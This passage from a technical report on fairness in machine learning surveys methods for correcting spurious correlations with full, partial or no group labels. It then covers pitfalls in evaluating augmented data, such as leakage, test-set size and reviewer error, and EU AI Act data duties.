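Most methods that narrowed a gap between groups in these experiments used group labels. Fair-SMOTE requires the sex of the person in every row, and Chameleon counts the portraits of each racial group before generating new ones. Many datasets have no such labels, and adding them can be expensive. To label online comments, for example, someone would have to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions. Algorithms can work with few or no group labels, but only by relying on assumptions that they can't test against the data.

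### Two worlds with identical data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses pictures of handwritten digits to explain the difficulty. Each shows a red or green 0 or 1 and has a label of 0 or 1. Red counts as 0 and green as 1.

| | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 63.75% |
| Only the colour matches | 21.25% |
| Only the shape matches | 11.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% |

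Two processes could have produced this dataset. In the "shape world", the label comes from the shape, with errors in 25% of cases, and someone then adds a colour that matches the label 85% of the time. In the "colour world", the label comes from the colour, with errors in 15% of cases, and someone then draws a shape that matches the label 75% of the time. The spurious feature is the one added after the label, because it may change in the next batch of pictures.

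The argument then runs as follows:

1. A method receives only the pictures and their labels.
2. Both worlds produce every combination of shape, colour and label at the same rate.
3. The method therefore produces the same model in both worlds, apart from random variation.
4. A model that uses colour becomes unreliable in the shape world when the colouring changes, and a model that uses shape becomes unreliable in the colour world when the shapes change.
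5. So no method can produce a useful model that is reliable in both.

Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because the two worlds would look the same in a sample of any size. Augmentation doesn't help either unless someone knows which world the pictures came from. Recolouring them at random would remove the spurious feature in the shape world, but in the colour world it would remove the only feature that should decide the label.

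Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose that data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and nobody recorded which environment each example came from. Then another process could always have produced the same data, and in that process some of the spurious features would be legitimate.

Existing methods were tested in both worlds on new pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. EIIL uses a biased model to infer the environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is given the environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

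| Method | Environments recorded? | Accuracy, shape world | Accuracy, colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL in effect assumes that whatever an ordinary model relies on is spurious. An ordinary model relies mainly on colour in both worlds, because colour predicts the label better, so the assumption is right in the shape world and badly wrong in the colour world.

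### What can break the tie

IRM succeeded because the training pictures came from two batches, and the two worlds look different once the batches are separate.

| | Shape matches label, batch 1 | Shape matches label, batch 2 | Colour matches label, batch 1 | Colour matches label, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape world | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour world | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

If nobody recorded the batches, other information may do instead, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, searches this extra information, Z, for a way to split the data that makes spurious features unstable. Let H(Y | A) be the average loss of the best possible prediction of the label Y from A, and let ρ(Z) be a split based on Z. ZIN needs

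H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every split, and

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some split,

where X_v stands for the legitimate features, X_s for any one spurious feature and C for a positive constant. The equality means that the split adds nothing for someone who already knows the legitimate features. The inequality means that every spurious feature has some split in which its relation to the label changes. Under some further technical assumptions, these conditions are both sufficient and necessary for ZIN to find the legitimate features.

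A team can't make a suitable Z from the training data alone. A split that can depend freely on each example's own label breaks the equality because it reveals the label. Separate information can also break the equality, as climate does when the task is to identify land cover, because it helps to predict vegetation directly. In a test of this task on satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy in Africa using location as Z and 62.5% using climate.

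Lin and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on CelebA faces in which smiling correlated with sex. Without sex labels, ZIN raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3% by using seven other recorded attributes, while IRM reached 75.0% with sex labels. ZIN did not improve accuracy when it used only one of the seven attributes. The seven included high cheekbones, a questionable choice because smiling lifts the cheeks.

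The other option is to assume something about the spurious feature itself, for example that ordinarily trained models rely on it heavily or that it varies more between clusters of examples than the legitimate features do. These assumptions are often reasonable, but the digits example shows that a method can't detect when they are false.

Even a perfect record of environments shows only which predictors are stable, not whether they are fair. If a company's assessors mark down career breaks in every office and every year, a career break is a stable predictor of a bad rating, and IRM would not penalize a model for using it.

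### Group labels on every training example

Researchers often compare methods on two image tasks. In Waterbirds, a model must tell landbirds from waterbirds, and about 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the CelebA task, the model must tell whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the model is least accurate.

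With a group label on every training example, a team can balance by group and class, or it can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its goal as finding the model θ that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss of θ in group g).

Their algorithm starts by giving every group the same weight, then repeats three steps:

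1. Take a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

For example, if two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.62. The group with the larger loss then has more influence on the model until its loss falls.

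Balancing sets each group's influence before training, but groups of equal size may not be equally hard to learn. On the image tasks, sampling every group equally often did modestly worse than group DRO, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. The gap was larger on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words such as "never" were the spurious feature. Balanced sampling scored 64.8% there, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that balancing put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others.

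Group labels were not enough by themselves. With standard settings on CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly and had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new images. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest training error, so it has no group to favour when the network makes no training errors. A much stronger penalty on large coefficients prevented the perfect fit. Group DRO then reached 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same kind of penalty reached 37.8%.

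### Group labels on a small subset

A network may have learned the legitimate feature but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on images with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% on images of birds against a plain grey background.

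Their remedy changes only the network's last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a small set of other examples with group labels. Keep every example of its smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the network's features for these examples, with a penalty that lets it ignore irrelevant features.
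5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and use the average weights as the new last layer.

This gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. A team planning augmentation may therefore be able to collect a small balanced set of real examples, which is cheaper than filling every cell of a large training set.

Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned the legitimate feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit perfectly predicted the type of vehicle, retraining could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy, but it could when even 1% of the training images broke the pattern. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*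 (2023) and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Group labels for choosing the settings

Just Train Twice, a method by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels during training:

1. Train a model briefly, so that it learns the easy patterns but doesn't memorise the exceptions.
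2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model on data in which the listed examples appear many times and the others once.

On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it, which implies about 257 images in all. Other figures reported by Liu and colleagues imply that over half of the list was waterbirds on water, where the background is helpful. These images were probably included because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the images in the dataset. The method is therefore partly a form of class balancing, and removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

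Liu and colleagues' method needs no group labels for training, but they used a validation set with group labels to choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong. They chose these settings by worst-group accuracy. When they chose by average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. CVaR training, which Liu and colleagues also tested, minimises the average loss on the share of examples that the model predicts worst, whatever their group.

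| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Balanced sampling | Training and settings | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Last layer and settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Settings only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| CVaR training | Settings only | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
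| CVaR training | None | 62.0% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |

The figures come from three papers, so small differences between them mean little. For example, ordinary training on Waterbirds scored 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests but 60.0% in one of Sagawa and colleagues' tests. Still, neither Just Train Twice nor CVaR training had a clear advantage over ordinary training when group labels were not used at all. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods in this literature use group labels to choose their settings, including those that train without them.

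The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, but only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

These scores are dated because they come from networks that are small by current standards. Later comparisons give less reason to rank the methods. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods on three image datasets and found that no method was best overall. Methods that change the training data, such as oversampling by group, did best on the whole, and methods that adjust a finished model did worst, but results varied greatly between datasets. The paper is inconsistent about the choice of fairness measure, since its abstract reports significantly different results under different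 measures, while its list of key findings describes the methods as insensitive to that choice.

Tan and colleagues found that well-tuned ordinary training is hard to beat. This finding and the Just Train Twice results suggest that a team with few group labels should use some of them to choose settings before trying a more elaborate algorithm.

### Training and tuning without group labels

Some methods need no group labels, even for tuning. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) protect every possible group above a chosen size. Their method minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the whole dataset, counting examples whose loss is below the threshold η as zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 1 contributes 0.25 and one with a loss of 2 contributes 2.25, so the worst predictions dominate the average.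 The user must still supply a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the population.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this method on a system that suggests the next word as people type tweets. Among users typing in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Keeping these users matters because people who leave no longer supply data for the next version. But the researchers call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that suffer from historical bias. It also can't distinguish a minority from a collection of outliers.

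Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid the outliers. Their method trains two models in turn:

1. The main model learns to predict the label from weighted training examples.
2. A second model sees each example's features and label, but not its group. It learns to give high scores to the kinds of example on which the main model has large losses.
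3. Each example gets a weight of 1 plus its score divided by the average score, and the main model trains again.

In these experiments, the second model was linear, so it could single out a region such as "high earners who work short hours" but not scattered, unrelated mistakes. The method helps a protected group only if the group's errors fall in such a region.

On Adult, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.867 to 0.881 for the worst-served group and from 0.875 to 0.942 for the smallest. Weighting by recorded group and class gave 0.877 and 0.932, so the group labels added nothing there. On COMPAS, the area for the worst-served group fell from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues point out that a simple model could infer race from the other columns only 61% of the time in COMPAS, compared with 90% in Adult, and they also suspect errors in the COMPAS labels. These results measure how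 well the model ranks people within each group, not whether it approves men and women at similar rates.

Yan, Kao and Ferrara (2020), in *Fair Class Balancing*, apply the same idea to oversampling. They found that common ways of balancing classes made unfairness worse in real data, and proposed an alternative that uses clusters of similar records as stand-ins for protected groups. They report that it improves fairness while keeping predictions accurate. Its success must depend on what the clusters capture. In Adult, a column that records husbands and wives could help to separate men from women, but clusters might equally separate young people from old or city-dwellers from farmers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose another classifier for data without sensitive attributes, which they observe are becoming harder to obtain as privacy concerns grow.

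### When the class labels are missing

A bank may know every applicant's sex but not whether most of them would have repaid a loan, so it has group labels but lacks most class labels. *Fair-SSL* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu, 2022) addresses this problem.

Fair-SSL trains one logistic regression on men and another on women, and keeps a row's label only if both models predict it. It then selects a small set of these rows with equal numbers in each combination of group and class. It trains a model on this set to label the remaining rows, keeps the predictions made with at least 70% confidence, and uses Fair-SMOTE to balance the result. Across ten datasets, Fair-SSL performed about as well as three methods that used all the labels.

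The Fair-SSL experiments used the class label of every training row, although the paper describes the method as needing only 10% of them. The procedure trained two logistic regressions on the labelled data, then compared their predictions with every row's label before choosing which rows to keep. A bank with labels for only 10% of its applicants could not make the same selection. Fair-SSL also needs the protected attribute throughout, so it does not help a team that lacks group labels.

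### Wrong group labels

Group labels can also be wrong, especially if a program guessed them. Even small error rates do damage when one group is much larger than another. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Suppose a team copies images until the four recorded groups are equal in size, but a random share of the background labels is wrong.

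| Wrong background labels | Images recorded as "waterbird on land" | Of these, really on land | Waterbirds really on land after balancing | Odds ratio between bird and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 56 | 50% | 1 |
| 1% | 66 | 55 | 42% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 106 | 53 | 25% | 8.8 |
| 10% | 156 | 50 | 16% | 26 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, about 53 waterbirds on water are recorded as "waterbird on land", as many as really belong in that group. Balancing with poor labels still weakens the association, since 5% of waterbirds were on land before balancing and the odds ratio was 359. But the result falls far short of the team's aim, even though the team's own count would show four equal groups.

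The same errors hide part of any gap that remains. If a model finds 80% of qualified men and 60% of an equal number of qualified women, and 10% of each group is recorded as the other sex, the measured rates are 78% and 62%. The gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20.

Guessed labels are often worse than labels with random errors, because their errors follow a pattern. A program that infers sex from occupation will tend to record female engineers as men. Balancing the data by sex then adds more examples of women in typically female jobs, and the model learns even less about the women it was already likely to misjudge.

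Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that group DRO can keep a high worst-group accuracy even with imperfectly specified groups. Liu and colleagues tested it on toxic-comment classification, using only whether a comment mentioned any demographic identity as group information, and then measured accuracy separately for eight identities. The lowest accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without group labels, did about as well, so the result may be due more to this dataset than to group DRO.

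### Groups that nobody named

Methods that look for a model's mistakes can find groups that nobody thought to name when the labels are right. For example, a waterbird on land has the correct label, so a model that relies on the background misclassifies it, and the mistake is visible.

When the labels themselves are prejudiced, a model's prejudiced predictions count as correct. In the hiring example, the assessors rated every woman with a career break unsuitable, and a model can learn this pattern perfectly. It then has almost no loss on these women, so Just Train Twice does not list them as errors and Lahoti and colleagues' second model gives them no extra weight.

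Random errors in the labels cause the opposite problem. If a clerk records some high-earning women as low earners, a good model will predict that they are high earners and appear to be wrong. A method that gives more weight to apparent mistakes then pushes the model towards the false labels. As Lahoti and colleagues added wrong labels to the Adult dataset, both their method and the one from Hashimoto and colleagues got worse. The latter deteriorated sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

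Other kinds of human knowledge can replace group labels. Alavi's method uses exact image edits, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest outlining the relevant object in each picture. Both require someone to recognise first that the background is a problem. For the women with career breaks, someone would have to doubt the ratings and get better evidence of who was suitable.

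## Testing, human review and legal duties

A model can look fair because its test data have the same faults as its training data. A team therefore has to check the data, the model and its decisions separately, in that order, because each check catches a failure that the others can miss.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Count the examples in every combination of group and class, before and after augmenting | Augmentation that shrinks a group's share or leaves a combination empty |
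| 2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets before augmenting | Test scores inflated by copies of training examples |
| 3. Leave the test set unaugmented | Scores that describe an artificial population |
| 4. Train a control model with no augmentation, or with less | Blaming or crediting augmentation for a gap that was already there |
| 5. Compare errors and calibration by group at matched thresholds | A threshold shift that looks like a change in bias, or probabilities that are wrong for one group |
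| 6. Review examples from every combination by hand | Wrong labels and impossible examples |
| 7. Monitor decisions and outcomes after release | Biases that the training and test data share, and changes in the population |

### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom had a complication that nothing in the records predicts. The team copies each of the 20 records until it appears 49 times, making 980 rows, and then moves a random fifth of all the rows to a test set. About ten copies of each copied record land in the test set and 39 in the training set. A model that memorises its training data labels all the test copies correctly, so its recall is 100%, although it would be useless for a new patient. If the team had set aside a fifth of the patients before copying, the test set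 would have had about four patients with the complication, and none of their records would have been in the training set.

Leakage can also hide a gap between groups, because it inflates test scores most for the group that the team multiplied most. Balancing the 10,000 Adult rows by sex and income turns 2,064 high-earning men and 336 high-earning women into 4,560 rows each. If the team does this by copying rows before splitting the data, about 85% of the high-earning men's test rows have a duplicate in the training set, as do practically all of the high-earning women's. A model that memorises its training rows would then appear to identify high-earning women more reliably than high-earning men.

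SMOTE causes the same problem with near-copies. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation of more than 20 studies that had reported almost perfect predictions of preterm birth. The scores fell sharply when the investigators split the data before oversampling. Intharah and colleagues found eight studies of this kind of leakage in PubMed, and all eight reported inflated results.

Resampling before splitting the data is a common mistake. Of the 110 applications they examined in full, 46 resampled before splitting, 41 resampled only the training data, and the order was not reported for 23. After weighting by period of publication, they estimate that 37% of applications resample before splitting, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. They could not obtain another 34 papers in their sample, and those papers may differ from the ones they examined.

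Splitting the rows first is not always enough. All of a patient's X-rays have to go on the same side of the split. A generator can also carry test data into training. *RadAnnotate* (2026) used a language model to write artificial radiology reports based on real ones, and removed from the test set every real report in the generator's pool of examples.

### What the test set should contain

In 46 of the 110 applications, the researchers resampled the test data too. This makes precision look far better than it will be in use. Suppose a model finds 80% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. If half the test patients are sick, 89% of its alarms are correct, but in a clinic where 5% of patients are sick, only 30% of its alarms are correct.

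A team also has to choose settings without using the test set. Among 71 studies that evaluated resampling methods, Intharah and colleagues found that 35 had used results on the evaluation data to choose settings. The share rose from 36% of studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021. A team that tries 20 strengths of augmentation and reports the one with the smallest gap on the test set has partly selected for luck. It should choose the strength on a validation set and use the test set once.

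An unaugmented test set still has whatever prejudices went into its labels. The company in the hiring example would therefore need to test against different evidence, such as scores on a work sample marked without names or career histories.

### The control model

Only half of the applications (55 of 110) compared their model with a version trained without resampling. Such comparisons can show that augmentation makes a model worse. In *RadAnnotate*, adding 30% synthetic data to real reports slightly lowered performance on three of the four types of medical finding the model had to label.

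For large image networks, a model trained without augmentation may be too weak to be a useful control, so a model trained with milder augmentation is a better one. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each class's accuracy under the standard cropping strength with its best accuracy at any strength they tried. This comparison identifies classes that the standard strength may harm, but it exaggerates the harm because the best of ten noisy results is partly luck. Repeating the comparison with new training runs and different images would remove most of the exaggeration.

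The two models should then make positive predictions equally often. If the control flags 12% of patients and the augmented model flags 30%, the team can lower the control's threshold on the validation set until it also flags about 30%. If the gap between groups still differs between the two models, the difference comes from how they rank people. The team also needs results at the threshold it will use in practice, because that threshold determines the decisions people will face.

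The team checks calibration by comparing the average predicted risk in each group with the share of that group who had the event, both overall and within risk bands such as 10–20%. Oversampling often damages calibration, yet only two of the 110 applications assessed it.

### Robustness scouting

One comparison with a control can show that a class lost accuracy, but not the strength at which the loss began. To find that strength, a team has to train many models. Angelakis and Rass estimate that repeating the original cropping experiments in full would take 1,860. They propose a cheaper procedure, "data augmentation robustness scouting":

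1. Choose a network, a dataset and an augmentation.
2. Train the network on part of the data at a series of increasing strengths.
3. Measure accuracy on every class at each strength.
4. Repeat the series a few times and average the results.
5. Where a class begins to lose accuracy, repeat the procedure with smaller steps.

They trained 112 models, using four runs per strength instead of 20 and raising the share of each side cropped away in steps of 3–4 percentage points instead of 1.

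The results apply only to the combination of network and transformations tested. Accuracy on dresses began to fall rapidly when crops removed 30% of each side with one network, 40% with another and 47% with a third. Adding mirroring also made losses begin with less cropping. A team that tests cropping alone and then adds three other transformations may exceed the safe strength without knowing it.

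Angelakis and Rass chose four runs because further runs hardly changed the average accuracy. Accuracy on a single class varies more than the average does, so four runs can reveal a collapse in a class's accuracy but may miss a drop of a few percentage points.

High accuracy on a class can also be misleading. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In training without mirroring, accuracy on its shark class was highest, at 59%, when the training crops were only 4 × 4 pixels. The network had probably learned to label many different pictures "shark". Counting false positives for each class would expose this.

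The same procedure could find the augmentation strength at which accuracy begins to fall for a group of people, if it tested each combination of group and class instead of each object class. But each combination would need enough people to measure the drop.

### How many test cases a 5-point gap needs

Suppose a model finds 80% of the sick men and 75% of the sick women. If the test set has equal numbers of sick men and sick women, the number needed from each group is approximately

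n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With recalls of 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,090.

Recall depends only on people who have the disease, so if 10% of each group has it, the test needs about 10,900 people per group. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample would need about 218,000 people to include that many from the smaller group.

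The problem remains even when the majority group is very large. The next table shows the smallest gap that the test would detect four times out of five if the majority group's recall were known to be exactly 80%.

| Sick people tested in the smaller group | Smallest detectable gap in recall |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 300 | 7 points |
| 588 | 5 points |

Groups with few training examples, for whom augmentation is most tempting, usually have few test cases too. A test set made from a fifth of the 10,000 Adult rows would have about 67 high-earning women and 413 high-earning men, and a test would detect a real 5-point gap between them only about one time in seven. The Boston heart-failure data include only about six deaths among Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, so even if the test set contained all of them, missing one more would lower recall by about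 17 points.

A "non-significant" gap in such a group is therefore not evidence of fairness. The team should report the range of gaps consistent with the data, which for the Adult example is about 11 points either side of the estimate. Augmenting the test set would narrow the calculated range without reducing the real uncertainty.

Recruiting more real people from the small group does help. The groups' shares of the test set need not match the population, because the team computes recall within each group. Running the control and the augmented model on the same people also helps. If the two models disagree on 10% of a group's sick members, testing about 306 sick members from that group is enough to detect a 5-percentage-point change in its recall.

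Testing many groups increases the risk of finding a gap that isn't real. If there are no real gaps, ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a surprising result needs confirmation on new data.

### What reviewers can judge

Human reviewers can check whether an example's label still fits. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested how much this could improve accuracy. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write training texts for eight classification tasks. Settings that made the texts more varied also produced more texts with wrong labels. Correcting all the wrong labels raised the accuracy of models trained on the most varied texts by 14.4 percentage points. Removing texts that fitted none of the labels did not help, possibly because it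 left fewer examples.

Correcting labels on 180 texts was enough for the trained models to outperform GPT-3 itself, because a small model could learn from those corrections and apply them to the remaining texts. However, the researchers simulated the reviewer with reference labels, so the results show what a nearly perfect reviewer could achieve.

Human reviewers miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, one annotator checked control images whose labels the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If a reviewer with this record finds errors in 10% of a dataset, the true share is about 14%. A team can measure how many errors its own reviewers miss by mixing known errors into their work, preferably with a separate measurement for each group of people in the dataset.

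Whether reviewers find errors also depends on how many examples they see and how those are sampled. If 2% of the examples in one combination of group and class are wrong, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes has to see about 150 examples from that combination for a 95% chance of finding an error. A random sample of 150 from the whole dataset would include only about seven or eight from a combination that makes up 5% of it.

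Judging whether an image is plausible is harder. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, Wu, Kurugol and colleagues (2024) generated X-rays of a fracture that can indicate child abuse, to enlarge a small training set. Three experienced radiologists judged 100 real and 100 generated images. They diagnosed 94% of the generated images correctly but were right only 53% of the time about whether an image was real.

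All three readers found all 50 generated fractures but missed real fractures in nine of 150 readings, perhaps because the generator produced few subtle fractures. If so, each generated image could pass review even though the collection lacked the cases that doctors find hardest. The team would notice this only by comparing the miss rates on real and generated images.

Other specialists also had trouble telling real images from synthetic ones. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists correctly classified 49% and 52% of brain scans and called most scans real. In *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images*, five of six readers did little better than chance.

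Reviewers can also disagree so much that the choice of reviewer determines which images are kept. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, one dermatologist accepted 9% of the generated images as real and another accepted 46%. The stricter one also rejected 49% of the real photographs. If a reviewer has seen mostly light skin and finds pictures of dark skin less realistic, removing the images that reviewer rejects would undo some of the balancing. Counting rejections by skin-tone group would show whether this is happening.

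### What reviewers miss

People who look at individual examples are poor at noticing proportions. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 769 people saw images used to train a system for recognising emotions. In some versions, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias. They tended to notice it only when they saw the system make more mistakes with one race.

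Black participants were more likely to see a problem, especially when the unhappy faces were all Black, so it may help to include reviewers from the affected group. But the participants were members of the public, and a program that counts faces by race and emotion would find the pattern.

Reviewers may miss errors in generated images even when they have the expertise to recognise them. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, showed 31 dermatologists three real photographs and one generated image of vitiligo, a disease that removes skin colour. Eight of nine trainees spotted the generated image, but only eight of 22 experienced doctors did. The three leading specialists all missed it. Once they knew which image was generated, all three pointed out that the hair had kept its colour where the skin had lost it, which is biologically unlikely.

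The study used only one generated image, so it can't show that experience makes doctors worse at this task. It does suggest asking reviewers specific questions, such as whether hair and skin colour are consistent, instead of whether the picture looks real. The three specialists agreed perfectly about the generated image, so agreement between reviewers is not evidence that they are right.

Likewise, assessors who share a prejudice against career breaks will approve each other's ratings. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who form an opinion of an annotator may let that annotator's errors pass, or judge good work too harshly. Hiding who or what produced an example reduces this problem, but only outside evidence can challenge a belief that all the reviewers hold. These experiments measured accuracy and realism, so they don't show how much human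 review narrows gaps between groups.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find problems that the original data could not show, such as errors on a new patient population or on a group that was too small to test. Such monitoring is rare in published work on resampling. Of the 110 applications that Intharah and colleagues read, six tested the model on data from another source, and none reported results from actual use.

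The team needs to keep recording group membership, decisions and eventual outcomes, and to decide in advance how large a gap between groups will prompt an investigation. Some errors can't be detected from these records. For example, a lender learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether refused applicants would have, so it can't calculate recall from its own records. A rising refusal rate for women would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove an error.

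### European law in December 2026

In the European Union, some of these checks will become legal duties. Article 10 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures against those biases and identify gaps in the data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

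Article 10 covers the preparation of data, including labelling and "enrichment", and augmented examples are part of a training set, though the article does not mention augmentation by name. It also leaves unclear whether a deliberately balanced training set is still "sufficiently representative". A provider would be wise to record why it changed the proportions and to test the model on data with real-world proportions.

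These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

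Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which data-protection law restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analysed the AI Act's original rule on this conflict, Article 10(5). The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a broader rule, Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new rule extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias.

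The conditions are binding on anyone who uses the permission:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
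- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's general data-protection rules still apply as well. They also govern data on sex and age, which are not special categories.

Augmentation can make personal data harder to delete. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that uses the points in a purely synthetic SMOTE dataset to reconstruct the real records they lie between. It recovered 85% of the rare-class records on average and made no false identifications. A team that deletes the original records but keeps the SMOTE rows may therefore still hold sensitive personal data.

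### Guidelines and standards

In January 2026, while the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data-protection authorities issued a non-binding joint opinion on it. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that sensitive data continue to be used to correct bias only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards. The final law includes both requirements.

Under item 13 of TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, authors who used a method for class imbalance, such as oversampling, should state why and how they did so, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. This would help readers spot a model that overestimates risk, although a paper can follow the item and still describe a bad choice of method. The guideline is not law, but a journal can make following it a condition of publication.

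Technical standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, defines data augmentation as creating synthetic samples by modifying or using existing data, but this definition does not include a method for testing the result.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Union cited delays in preparing these standards among its reasons for the Digital Omnibus. Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum number of test cases, so providers preparing for 2027 have to choose and justify their own.
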